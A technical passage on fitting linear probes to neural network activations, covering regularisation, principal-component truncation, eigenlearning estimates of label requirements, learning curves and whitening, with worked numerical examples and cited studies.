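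The ranking reverses if the feature lies on a high-variance direction, with amplitude 10 and noise 10, and there are also 50 low-variance directions of pure noise. The best possible accuracy is still 84.1%. With 100 examples, least squares would get only about 71% on average because it fits noise along all 50 directions, while the difference of means would get about 84% because it gives them almost no weight. So the right penalty depends on where in the eigenspectrum the feature lies, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance.

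### Logistic probes and the maximum margin

For yes/no features, most researchers use logistic regression, which minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is an example's margin, the score multiplied by the label +1 or −1. While the margins are small, this is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. Minimising that with an added penalty of (κ/2)‖w‖², for balanced classes, gives a weight of

w ≈ 2c / (σ² + 4κ)

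along each principal direction. This is the ridge formula again, so a strongly penalised logistic probe behaves like a strongly penalised ridge probe, and it too ends up at the difference of means as the penalty grows.

With a light penalty, the outcome depends on whether a linear probe can perfectly separate the two classes in the training data. If the classes overlap, the weights stay finite. If the noise is also normal with the same covariance in both classes, the direction of the weights approaches that of the least-squares weights as the number of examples grows.

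A linear probe can often separate the training labels perfectly, and almost always can when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset and could separate the training labels in 152 of them. When the labels are separable, an unpenalised logistic probe has no best weights, because scaling up weights that separate the labels always reduces the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent still converges to the direction of the maximum-margin probe. Convergence is extremely slow, so the direction of the fitted probe may depend on when the software stopped.

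The maximum-margin probe is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. To see how it treats quiet directions, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the problem in whitened coordinates. Divide each principal coordinate by its standard deviation σᵢ, and multiply the matching weight by σᵢ to get vᵢ = σᵢwᵢ. Every score stays the same, but the squared length of the weights becomes

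‖w‖² = Σᵢ vᵢ²/σᵢ²

The size of vᵢ is the spread that direction i adds to the scores. One unit of spread from a direction with a variance of 100 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared weights, while one unit from a direction with a variance of 0.02 adds 50. The maximum-margin probe minimises this sum, so it relies on high-variance directions wherever they can separate the classes. A logistic probe with an ordinary penalty on squared weights has the same sum in its objective, multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

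A training set of four hidden states shows how large the effect can be. The two positive examples have coordinates (8, 0.6) and (6, −0.8), with the loud direction first, and the two negative examples have the same coordinates with both signs flipped. The variances along the two directions are 50 and 0.5. Least squares gives weights of 0.14 and −0.2, which put every margin at exactly 1. The maximum-margin weights are about 0.164 and −0.022. With these weights, the second example's margin is still 1, the first's rises to 1.3, and the weight vector is about a third shorter. The maximum-margin fit gives the quiet direction about a ninth of its least-squares weight, even though no one chose a penalty.

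### Dropping low-variance components

Some researchers discard the low-variance directions by keeping only the top r principal components and fitting an ordinary probe on those. When the probe is least squares, this is called principal component regression. Each remaining direction keeps its full weight of c/σ², and every other direction gets zero. Ridge instead shrinks the weights gradually, with more shrinkage in directions of lower variance.

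Theory does not clearly favour either ridge regression or truncation to the top principal components. Dhillon, Foster and colleagues (2011), in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression*, showed that least squares on a suitable set of top components has at most four times the expected error of ridge. *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) finds that optimally tuned ridge is strictly better when all directions have equal variance. But *Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (2026) favours truncation over a family of methods that includes gradient descent, and like those methods, ridge shrinks low-variance directions most. The 2024 and 2026 results can both hold only if the 2026 result ignores constant factors, in which case truncation may still be somewhat worse than ridge on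 a particular problem.

The most detailed experiment on truncating probes comes from Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*. They took three image networks trained on ImageNet and fitted logistic probes to 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They replaced 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels with a random wrong class, varied the number of principal components the probe could use, and tested it on correctly labelled images. These are the results at 40% label noise:

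| Network | Accuracy with all components | Best accuracy with fewer components | Gain from equally small random projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 64.0% | 76.7% | 7.1 points |
| VGG-16 | 60.4% | 73.2% | 6.7 points |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.0% | 85.0% | 27.0 points |

Keeping around 40 to 60 components, out of 512 or 1,280, worked best. On EfficientNet-B0, truncation recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to label noise, bringing the probe close to the 88.8% it reached when trained on correct labels. On ResNet-18, truncation reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 21.7 points to 4.1.

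The random projections test whether it matters which directions the probe loses. They reduce the hidden states to fewer dimensions without regard to variance, and they still achieved between 40% and 75% of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving the probe fewer weights with which to fit wrong labels, and the rest came from removing the low-variance directions in particular.

Probes lost little accuracy without the later components because the classes differed mainly along high-variance directions. The first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the between-class signal, which Wang and Zhang measured by projecting the class means onto each component. That measure doesn't compare the signal with the noise, so it could understate what a probe can read from the later components. With correct labels, keeping all or most of the components gave the best accuracy, so the later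 ones didn't reduce accuracy and may have raised it slightly.

The gains also depended on a weak baseline. All the probes in the table used scikit-learn's default penalty (C = 1), which is very light for 5,000 examples. Wang and Zhang then set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to tune the probes. A probe with all the components and a tuned penalty beat truncation in all six combinations of network and noise level. On EfficientNet-B0 at 40% noise, it scored 85.9%, against 84.1% for truncation alone and 85.3% for truncation with a tuned penalty. They therefore recommend truncation for finding where a probe overfits, and an ordinary tuned penalty for fitting the probe itself.

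The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Using all the components was still best at 20% noise, and truncation gained only 1.7 points at 40%. All three networks were convolutional image classifiers trained with labels, and the class signal in such networks tends to have high variance.

Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, ran a similar experiment on Pythia language models. They computed principal components from pretraining text and trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With about 2,000 labels, keeping only the top principal components helped, especially at later model checkpoints. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was high again, which they attribute to weak alignment between sentiment and the highest-variance directions.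 Corrupting the training labels lowered the best number of components across nine datasets and two model sizes, in line with the results on image networks.

A feature that lies along a low-variance direction can still be important for prediction. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) gives four examples from regression, in response to some textbooks that advised dropping low-variance components on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". In a chemical engineering problem with nine predictors, the eighth component had only 0.06% of the variance but was important for the prediction. In a study of when the monsoon begins, the last of ten components had under 1% of the variance but was the third most important.

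Jolliffe's clearest case is the height of the cloud base above an airport. It depends on humidity, which is roughly the surface temperature minus the dew point. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud-base height. The two-activation example in the first section works the same way.

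Jolliffe's remedy was to keep the components that best predict the target, whatever their variance. This is hard with thousands of components and few labels, because some components will correlate with the target by chance. With 200 examples and 4,000 components of pure noise, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.27, which could easily exceed that of a real but weak feature. Anyone who selects components this way should use only the training data to do so and test the resulting probe on held-out examples.

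### What to use and how to tune it

For a feature that may be quiet, a good default is to keep all the components and use a ridge probe for a numerical target, or a logistic probe with a squared penalty for a yes/no feature. The penalty has to be tuned. Gao and colleagues describe a simple procedure for logistic probes:

1. Split the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets.
2. Subtract each activation's mean and divide by its standard deviation, using the training set only.
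3. Fit a probe for each of 100 penalties spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over six orders of magnitude.
4. Choose the penalty with the highest validation accuracy. In a tie, the larger penalty wins.
5. Refit on the training and validation sets together, reducing the penalty per example in proportion to the larger sample.
6. Divide each weight by the corresponding standard deviation to get a direction in the original activations.

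Standardising the activations stops a few outliers from dominating the penalty but, unlike whitening, it leaves correlations in place. In the two-activation example, both activations have a variance of 5, so the long axis still has nine times the variance of the short one after standardising.

Gao and colleagues compared this procedure with alternatives on six datasets and six language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, it reached 81.9% accuracy, 3.5 percentage points more than a logistic probe with scikit-learn's default penalty and 7.2 points more than the difference of means. At each probe's best layer, the gains were 3.1 and 4.0 points. Part of the gain over the difference of means may come from the threshold, which they placed halfway between the class means without tuning it.

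The choice of method mattered more for some features than for others. On the easiest dataset, Cities, every method scored about 98% or more at its best layer. On a dataset of sarcastic headlines, the difference of means scored 4 to 8 points lower than the tuned probe in all six models. At the best layer, the tuned probe scored 86.6% and xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, scored 86.4%.

Tuning also made the direction more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples and refitted, the median cosine similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the probe with the default penalty. The difference of means was even more stable, on average across layers. It may also be more robust to changes in the text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports small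 gaps between logistic and difference-of-means probes on most styles of medical question. But on questions in a "note" style, the difference of means ranked examples better in all four models, by 0.07 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. The difference of means takes almost no time to compute, so it's worth running alongside the tuned probe.

The eigenspectrum should determine the range of penalties to search. Ridge is practically least squares when λ/n is far below the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, and practically the difference of means when λ/n is far above the largest. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes a typical penalty search for probes with numerical targets, using leave-one-out cross-validation over 29 values of λ from 0.01 to 100,000. With 8,000 prompts, the top of that range would be λ/n = 12.5, far below the largest eigenvalue of the Llama-2-7B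 layer above, which is 25,570. If the best penalty is at either end of the range, the search should continue beyond that end.

Small validation sets make the choice unreliable. With 100 validation examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, larger than most of the gaps between methods that Gao and colleagues found. Cross-validation helps because it uses every training example for validation too. Choosing by average logistic loss also helps, because the loss changes smoothly with the penalty while accuracy changes in jumps.

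How the data is split also affects how probes compare. CounterFact, one of the six datasets, contains several statements about the same subject. When Gao and colleagues put all statements about a subject in the same split, their probe's lead over xRFM on that dataset fell from 1.9 points to zero.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that choosing a method by validation accuracy relies on correct validation labels. If a fraction η of yes/no labels are flipped at random, the measured accuracy is η + (1 − 2η) times the true accuracy. The better probe still scores higher on average, but at η = 0.4 the differences shrink to a fifth of their true size, and detecting them takes about 25 times as many examples. If the errors follow a pattern, a probe that has learned the pattern may score higher on the validation set than a more accurate one. When only some labels can be checked by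 hand, the validation and test labels should be checked first.

Plotting held-out accuracy against the penalty also gives a clue to whether the feature lies in a loud or quiet direction. In the table with one loud and one quiet direction, accuracy climbs from 50.0% to 83.7% as the penalty falls to zero, as expected for a quiet feature with enough labels. With a loud feature and many quiet noise directions, accuracy instead falls as the penalty becomes very small. If accuracy stays near chance at every penalty, tuning the penalty won't help, and the likely causes are too few labels, too little signal relative to noise, or a feature that the layer doesn't encode linearly.

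## Estimating how many labelled examples a weak feature needs

A probe that stays near chance at every penalty may have too few labels. Ridge regression theory uses the penalty and the eigenspectrum to predict roughly how many labels are enough. A researcher can measure the eigenspectrum from hidden states alone, and so can make this estimate before labelling anything.

### How directions compete for examples

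The simplest form of the theory comes from Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. They worked on kernel ridge regression, which includes the ridge probe as a special case. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the activation covariance, n the number of labelled examples and δ the ridge penalty, which the previous section wrote as λ. The learnability of principal direction i is

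Lᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

A direction's learnability is the fraction of its true weight that the probe recovers, averaged over training sets. If the best possible probe has a weight of 4 along a direction with a learnability of 0.25, probes trained on n examples will have an average weight of 1 along that direction.

The constant κ is the same for every direction. It is the positive number that solves

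n = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + κ) + δ/κ

The sum on the right is the total learnability of all the directions. It equals the number of labelled examples, n, minus the last term, which is the amount lost to the penalty. As n grows, κ falls and lower-variance directions become learnable. A direction whose variance equals κ has a learnability of exactly one half.

In the previous section's ridge formula, the cutoff on variance was the penalty per example, δ/n. Here the cutoff is κ, which is at least δ/n and is larger whenever the probe also learns other directions from the same examples. With no penalty and more examples than activations, κ is zero and every direction has a learnability of 1.

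Simon and colleagues proved that with no penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly n for any training set that the probe can fit perfectly, and that any penalty makes the total smaller. They also proved that raising the variance of one direction can only raise its own learnability and lower the others'. A feature can therefore become harder to learn because the layer also represents an unrelated, higher-variance feature.

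The expected squared error on new inputs is

E = E₀ · (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²),  with E₀ = n / (n − ΣLᵢ²)

Here vᵢ² is the variance in the target that direction i can predict, and ε² is the label noise, meaning the variance that no linear probe can predict. For a balanced ±1 label whose feature lies along one principal direction with signal amplitude a and noise variance s², v² is a²/(a² + s²) and ε² is s²/(a² + s²). So noise along the feature's direction counts as label noise even if every label is correct. E₀ measures how much the probe amplifies the errors in the bracket by fitting noise.

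Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, reached equivalent formulas with methods from statistical physics. (Their κ is n times the one used here.) They showed that the error depends on the target through how much of its variance the top directions can predict. They compared two tasks, telling handwritten 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, whose eigenspectra were almost identical. The top directions predicted more of the 0-or-1 label, and the error on that task fell faster as examples were added, as the formula predicted.

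Both derivations assume squared loss, independent examples and, in effect, principal coordinates that behave like independent normal variables. Hidden states are not normally distributed, so the last assumption needs testing. Simon and colleagues found that the predictions agreed well with results on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, but they note that the assumption fails in some constructed cases. Neither paper includes tests of probes on language models, whose activations often have extreme outliers. The formulas therefore give estimates that are best checked against a learning curve.

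### Half-learning a direction

Setting κ equal to a direction's variance λ gives the number of examples needed to half-learn it:

n_half = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ) + δ/λ

Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, with a variance of 100 along 10 principal directions and 1 along the other 990. For a high-variance direction, the terms for the 10 high-variance directions are 1/2 each and the terms for the 990 low-variance directions are 1/101 each, which adds up to about 15. For a low-variance direction, the high-variance terms are nearly 1 each and the low-variance terms are 1/2 each, which adds up to about 505.

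| Penalty | Examples to half-learn a loud direction | Examples to half-learn a quiet direction |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 15 | 505 |
| δ = 1,000 | 25 | 1,505 |

The same penalty adds 10 examples to the number needed for the high-variance direction and 1,000 for the low-variance one. A quick upper bound on the number needed is the sum of the penalty and the total variance, divided by the variance along the direction. Without a penalty, this gives 20 examples for a high-variance direction and 1,990 for a low-variance one.

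Many measured spectra fall off roughly as a power law, with λᵢ proportional to i^(−α). If α is greater than 1, there is no penalty and the spectrum continues indefinitely, half-learning the i-th direction takes about

n_half ≈ i · (π/α) / sin(π/α)

examples. With α = 2, the constant is 1.57, so the 1,000th direction needs about 1,570 examples. Its variance is a millionth of the first direction's, so even a penalty of one thousandth of the top variance adds another 1,000. With α = 1.2, the constant rises to 5.2. As α approaches 1, it grows without limit, and Simon and colleagues found exponents close to 1 for their CIFAR-10 kernels. A real layer has finitely many directions, and without a penalty n_half is always less than their number. Putting the measured eigenvalues into the sum is therefore safer than fitting a power law.

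How much one more label helps also depends on the spectrum. Each label raises a direction's learnability L in proportion to L(1 − L), so half-learned directions gain the most. In the 1,000-activation layer, the next label raises L by about 0.02 for a half-learned loud direction but by only 0.001 for a half-learned quiet one, because 989 other quiet directions are also half-learned at that point.

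For very quiet directions, the first labels make predictions worse. Simon and colleagues showed that the squared error initially rises for any direction with

λ < Σλⱼ² / (2(Σλⱼ + δ))

Without a penalty, the threshold in this layer is about 25. If the target depends only on a low-variance direction, each of the first few examples adds about 2.4% of the target's variance to the error, because the probe fits the pattern with higher-variance directions. So a negative held-out R² from a few dozen labels is not evidence that the feature is missing.

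### Half-learned does not mean half as accurate

The variance in the half-learning formula includes both signal and noise along the direction. Adding noise to a low-variance direction therefore lowers n_half, even though it makes the feature harder to read. The formula measures how much the probe shrinks a weight, which is only one of the factors that determine accuracy.

A probe's accuracy depends on both its average weights and the random errors in them. Suppose a feature produces half the variance along its direction, so the best possible accuracy is 84.1%. A probe for a loud feature should reach about 71% with 15 examples, while a probe for a quiet feature should reach only about 62% with 505, even though the two directions are equally well learned. The quiet feature's probe is less accurate because it has also half-learned 989 other quiet directions and fitted noise along all of them.

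Adding a penalty of 1,000 with the same 505 examples reduces the learnability of the quiet direction from 0.50 to 0.22. Yet the predicted accuracy rises by about one percentage point, and the squared error falls from 1.27 to 0.91, where 1 is the error from always guessing the average. For planning a dataset, n_half is a rough guide to how many labels a probe needs to start recovering a direction. An accurate probe will likely need several times as many.

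### Label noise when examples match activations

The amplification factor E₀ becomes very large when there is no penalty and n is close to d, the number of activations. All the learnabilities are then close to 1, so ΣLᵢ² is close to n and the denominator of E₀ is close to zero. The probe has just enough weights to fit every label, noise included, and those weights must take extreme values to do so.

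In the 1,000-activation layer, E₀ rises from about 2 with 500 examples to 10 with 900 and 11 with 1,100, then falls back to 2 with 2,000. A penalty of 1,000 lowers E₀ at 900 examples from 10 to about 1.2. The peak disappears when there is no label noise, but a feature with a low signal-to-noise ratio always has plenty of label noise.

Canatar and colleagues tested the simplest case, where all directions have equal variance, by simulating 800 normally distributed features. Without noise or a penalty, the error fell linearly to zero at 800 examples. With noise but still no penalty, it rose sharply at 800 examples and then fell again. When all directions have equal variance, the best penalty is the total activation variance multiplied by the ratio of label noise to predictable variance, regardless of the number of examples. This penalty eliminated the peak in both the theory and the experiments.

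### The difference of means

Ridge theory says little about how many labels a difference-of-means probe needs, because half-learning measures shrinkage and this probe has no penalty that shrinks anything. The calculation is short enough to do directly. Take n examples, half in each class, and let w be half the difference between the class means. Then

w = a·u + e

where u is the feature's direction and e is a random error with covariance N/n, N being the noise covariance. On a new input, the signal in the score averages a² in one direction or the other. The noise in the score has an average variance of wᵀNw. If u is an eigenvector of N with variance s², this is

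a²s² + tr(N²)/n

where tr(N²) is the sum of the squared noise eigenvalues. The first term is the unavoidable noise along u, and the second comes from errors in w. The separation between the classes, measured as signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, is

a² / √(a²s² + tr(N²)/n) = (a/s) / √(1 + n*/n),  with n* = tr(N²)/(a²s²)

With n* examples, the separation is 1/√2 times its limit of a/s. If a = s, accuracy is then about 76%, compared with a limit of 84.1%. An appendix to *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses the same classifier in terms of the participation ratio and the number of examples per class.

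If the noise has the spectrum of the 1,000-activation layer, tr(N²) is 10 × 100² + 990 = 100,990. A loud feature with a = 10 and s² = 100 has an n* of about 10. A quiet feature with a = 1 and s² = 1 has the same ratio of signal to noise, but its n* is about 101,000.

The quiet feature's n* is 200 times the 505 examples needed to half-learn a quiet direction. A small part of the difference arises because the spectrum now describes only the noise, so the quiet feature's direction has a total variance of 2 and takes about 340 examples to half-learn. The rest comes from the method and from the criterion, which is the size of one weight for half-learning but the accuracy of the whole probe for n*.

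To reach a separation of 1/√2 of the limit for the quiet feature, the difference of means needs about 101,000 examples, least squares 3,000 and the best ridge penalty 1,300. The ten loud directions contribute 99% of tr(N²), because the difference of means keeps any chance differences between the classes along them. Without those directions, the quiet feature's n* would be 990. Ridge and least squares estimate the loud directions accurately from a few dozen examples and then remove most of their effect.

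### When variance does not matter

As the first section noted, variance has no effect on how many labels least squares needs once examples outnumber activations. All the learnabilities are then 1, so the error formula reduces to

E = ε² · n/(n − d)

which contains no eigenvalues. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derive the same result for data with one unusually loud direction. The extra error from having finite data is the label noise times c/(1 − c), where c = d/n, however loud the direction is and however the target lines up with it. This is the textbook formula that matched the held-out error of the birth-year probe in the previous section.

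For classification with normal noise, the separation falls to 1/√2 of its limit at

n = d · (2 + s²/a²)

With 1,000 activations, this is 3,000 for both loud and quiet features when a = s, and 102,000 when a = 0.1 and s = 1.

The spectrum still affects the weights, which are noisiest along quiet directions, as the previous section showed. *LeJEPA* (2025) proves that, for a fixed total activation variance, the errors in least-squares weights have the smallest total variance when all directions are equally loud. The spectrum with 10 loud directions gives nearly twice the summed squared weight error of an even spectrum with the same total, but the same prediction error. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, favour layers with even spectra, partly because they minimise the worst-case error in the estimated parameters.

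When there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions (n < d), the covariance spectrum strongly affects accuracy, but results can look contradictory because papers measure error differently. Li and Sonthalia find that aligning the target with a high-variance direction often increases the error. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) predicts the lowest error when one direction has much higher variance than the others and is well aligned with the target. Li and Sonthalia fix the length of the true weight vector, so an aligned target has more variance to predict and the error can be larger, whereas the other paper divides the error by the target's variance.

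Li and Sonthalia's own formula supports the second finding once the error is divided in this way. Suppose there is no label noise, there are ten times as many activations as examples, and one direction has added variance ten times the background. The probe then misses 22.5% of the variance of a target aligned with that direction and 90% of the variance of a target at right angles to it. A high-variance feature therefore still needs fewer labels than a weak one for a probe to predict the same share of its variance.

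Few probing datasets have n well above d. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) used 643,000 training examples for the 2,304 activations of Gemma-2-2b, and trained probes to detect whether the word "True" or "False" after an answer was right. Linear discriminant analysis, which for two classes gives the same direction as least squares, had a ranking score of 0.77 on validation data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference of means scored 0.66. Regularising the covariance estimate made almost no difference to the discriminant probe. The formula predicts this, because with so much data the extra error should be under 0.4% of the label noise.

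However, the examples were repeated answers to 20,000 questions, so many were not independent. If each question counts as one example, the extra error could be around 13%. The difference of means may have done worse because it ignores correlated noise, or because n* is far above 643,000. More labels would help only if n* is the reason.

### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a different way to predict whether a probe has enough data. The method computes the average outer product of each hidden state with itself, which Huang calls the Fisher operator, and takes its top k eigenvectors. To estimate the sampling error, the method splits the data in two, computes the operator on each half, and takes half the largest singular value of the difference. Huang predicts that the probe is stable if this error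 is smaller than the eigengap, which is the difference between the operator's k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues.

The reasoning is that a large gap keeps the estimated top-k subspace close to the true one, which keeps the probe's predictions close to those of the best probe in that subspace. Huang concludes that a sample size of order

n ≳ log(d) / gap²

is enough. This short form hides the part that matters most. Multiplying every activation by 2 multiplies gap² by 16, so the formula would ask for a sixteenth as many examples from the same data. The appendix gives a fuller version, 32v/gap² · log(2d/p), where p is the allowed probability of failure and v is a variance term that rescales along with gap².

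The two versions give very different numbers. In the 1,000-activation layer with the quiet feature, the feature's direction has variance 2 and the next direction has variance 1, so the gap is 1. The short form with a constant of one gives 7 examples. The full version, with v calculated for normal hidden states and p = 5%, gives about 71 million. A tuned ridge probe needs about 10,000 to come within 1.5 percentage points of its ceiling. The log(d) dependence is also less favourable than it looks, because v grows with the total variance. Gupta (2026) notes in *The Geometry of Saturation* that the error in an estimated covariance matrix depends on its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variance.

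Huang tested the principle on synthetic data drawn from normal and heavy-tailed distributions, with 100 to 1,000 examples. The subspace error stayed below the predicted bound, and in one experiment the probe became unreliable below about 500 examples. These results support the geometric argument, but none of the experiments used a trained network. Huang also presents the condition as sufficient rather than necessary.

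Other problems are more serious for a weak feature. The proof assumes that the best weights within the subspace are already known, so n is the number of hidden states needed to find the subspace, not the number of labels needed to fit the probe. The matrix doesn't use labels either, so every feature at a layer gets the same result for a given k. The principle also assumes that the top-k subspace contains the task. If a feature lies outside that subspace, the probe can be stable and still perform at chance, just as the hard feature in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues was unreadable from the top two components.

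The number of components needed can even depend on the test data. Bhandari and colleagues trained nonlinear probes on the top directions of Gemma's hidden states. With 16 directions, a probe kept 72% of its above-chance score on questions from the dataset it was trained on. On PopQA, which covers less well-known entities, the 16-direction probe did not score significantly above chance, but a 256-direction probe matched the full probe. Passing Huang's test is therefore poor evidence that a weak feature has enough labels.

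### Drawing and reading a learning curve

A learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training labels, tests all these estimates directly. One way to draw it is:

1. Set aside a test set and keep it fixed. If several examples come from one question, document or person, keep them all on the same side of the split.
2. Choose training sizes that double each time, such as 100, 200, 400 and so on, and mark the number of activations on the plot.
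3. Draw ten or more random training sets of each size, sampling whole groups where examples are related.
4. Tune the penalty afresh for each training set, using only examples from that set.
5. Plot the average training and test accuracy with their spread, on a logarithmic scale for the number of labels. Add curves for least squares and the difference of means.

The penalty needs retuning at every size because its best value changes with n. If the penalty per example stays fixed, κ cannot fall below it, and the curve flattens however many labels are added. Simon and colleagues call this the regularisation-limited regime and show that training and test error are nearly equal in it. When a probe fits its training labels perfectly but does badly on test data, the number of labels or the label noise is limiting it.

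The formulas above predict these curves for the 1,000-activation layer. The loud and quiet features both have a = s, and the tuned ridge probe uses the best possible penalty. When there are fewer examples than activations, the least-squares probe uses the shortest weight vector that fits every label.

| Labels | Quiet feature, least squares | Quiet feature, tuned ridge | Quiet feature, difference of means | Loud feature, least squares | Loud feature, difference of means |
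|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57.9% | 57.9% | 51.3% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| 500 | 65.6% | 69.6% | 52.8% | 71.6% | 83.9% |
| 900 | 58.6% | 73.8% | 53.7% | 59.1% | 84.0% |
| 1,100 | 58.6% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| 2,000 | 71.8% | 78.3% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| 10,000 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 84.1% |

If performance dips when the number of labels is close to the number of activations, as in both least-squares columns, the penalty is too small. The tuned ridge probe was still improving at 900 labels, where the least-squares results alone could suggest that more data hurts. Above 1,000 labels, the least-squares curves for the loud and quiet features coincide. A large gap between the difference-of-means and tuned ridge probes suggests a quiet feature or correlated noise.

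A flat curve near chance is the hardest to interpret. The difference-of-means probe for the quiet feature gains less than three percentage points of accuracy between 100 and 1,100 labels, though it would reach 84.1% with enough labels. Distinguishing 51.3% accuracy from chance by two standard errors takes about 6,000 test examples. With a few hundred test examples, the curve would look the same as one for a feature that the layer lacks.

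A curve that flattens well above chance may have reached the best accuracy a linear probe can achieve. Least squares offers a check when there are clearly more examples than activations. Convert the test accuracy to a separation z, the value for which Φ(z) equals the accuracy, and solve

z = √(1 − c) · r² / √(r² + c)

for r, where c = d/n. The ceiling is then Φ(r). In the table, 71.8% with 2,000 labels gives z = 0.577 and r = 1, so the estimated ceiling is 84.1%. The estimate assumes normal noise with the same covariance in both classes, and repeating it at two or three sizes shows whether it is stable.

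A pilot study can help estimate how many examples are needed to compare two probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) recommends running both on a small dataset and putting half the difference in their performance into a generalisation bound, which can be solved for the number of training examples. With an 8:1:1 split between training, validation and test data, the whole dataset should be 1.25 times the size of the training set. Such bounds allow for unfavourable cases, so they tend to overestimate how much data is needed. If the two probes perform almost equally in the pilot, the comparison may not be worth pursuing.

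Gupta proposes a rule for when to stop labelling that doesn't need a test set. The rule uses an index, the effective rank of the within-class covariance divided by the number of examples per class, and labelling stops once it falls below 0.02. Across 49 classification tasks, including image tasks, the index had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the accuracy gained by doubling the labels, but this fell to 0.32 after controlling for the number of examples. Gupta's claim that invertible rescaling never affects the index is false, since whitening changes the effective rank. More importantly for a weak feature, the index measures how the noise is spread out, not where the feature lies. The gain over the last doubling on the learning curve measures the value of more labels for the feature itself.

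## Deciding whether to whiten the activations

In the 1,000-activation layer, a difference-of-means probe needs about 10,000 times as many labels for the quiet feature as for the loud one, although both have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Whitening removes that gap by giving every direction the same variance. It changes what a probe learns whenever the fitting method depends on scale, which is true of difference of means, ridge, penalised logistic regression and early-stopped gradient descent. It can't raise the best accuracy a linear probe can reach, and it doesn't change the predictions of least squares when examples outnumber activations.

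### What whitening does to signal and noise

If a researcher knows the noise covariance N exactly and uses it to whiten the activations, whitening divides the activations along each principal direction of N by the noise standard deviation s in that direction. The amplitude of a feature along that direction goes from a to a/s and the noise goes from s to 1, so their ratio stays the same. However, whitening changes the feature's size relative to the noise in other directions.

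In the previous section, n* was the number of examples at which a difference-of-means probe reaches 1/√2 of its best possible class separation. Before whitening, it is tr(N²)/(a²s²). After whitening, N is the identity matrix, tr(N²) is the number of activations d, and the formula becomes

n* = d·s²/a²

Both features in the example have a = s, so both now need 1,000 labels. That is about a hundredth of what the quiet feature needed before and a hundred times what the loud one needed.

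| Feature | n* before whitening | n* after whitening | Accuracy with 1,100 labels, before | Accuracy with 1,100 labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud (a = 10, s = 10) | 10 | 1,000 | 84.0% | 76.5% |
| Quiet (a = 1, s = 1) | 101,000 | 1,000 | 54.1% | 76.5% |

The probe recovers the high-variance feature less well after whitening because whitening amplifies noise in the low-variance directions as well as signal. Before whitening, the ten high-variance directions cause 99% of the error from chance differences between the class means. After whitening, every direction contributes equally, so the 990 low-variance directions cause 99%.

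Whitening can also raise n* by amplifying directions that contain almost nothing. If the layer had another 1,000 directions with a variance of 0.0001 and no signal, they would add almost nothing to tr(N²) and have almost no effect on an unwhitened probe. Whitening would give them as much influence as any other direction and double n* to 2,000 for both features.

Whitening also helps when noise along the feature's direction correlates with noise in other directions. A difference of means can't cancel such noise on the original activations, so it stayed at 64.4% in the second two-activation example, where the best probe gets 83.2%. Whitening removes these correlations, so a difference of means on the whitened activations can approach 83.2%. Its weights, converted back to the original activations, are N⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, which is linear discriminant analysis.

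### Where whitening starts to help

For a feature that lies along one principal direction of the noise, whitening reduces the number of labels needed when d·s²/a² is less than tr(N²)/(a²s²). The signal amplitude cancels, leaving

s² < √(tr(N²)/d)

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square of the noise eigenvalues. Whitening therefore helps a difference-of-means probe if the noise variance along the feature's direction is below this value. In the example layer, this threshold is about 10, between the quiet directions at 1 and the loud ones at 100. A researcher who already has the participation ratio can compute the threshold as the average noise variance multiplied by √(d/participation ratio).

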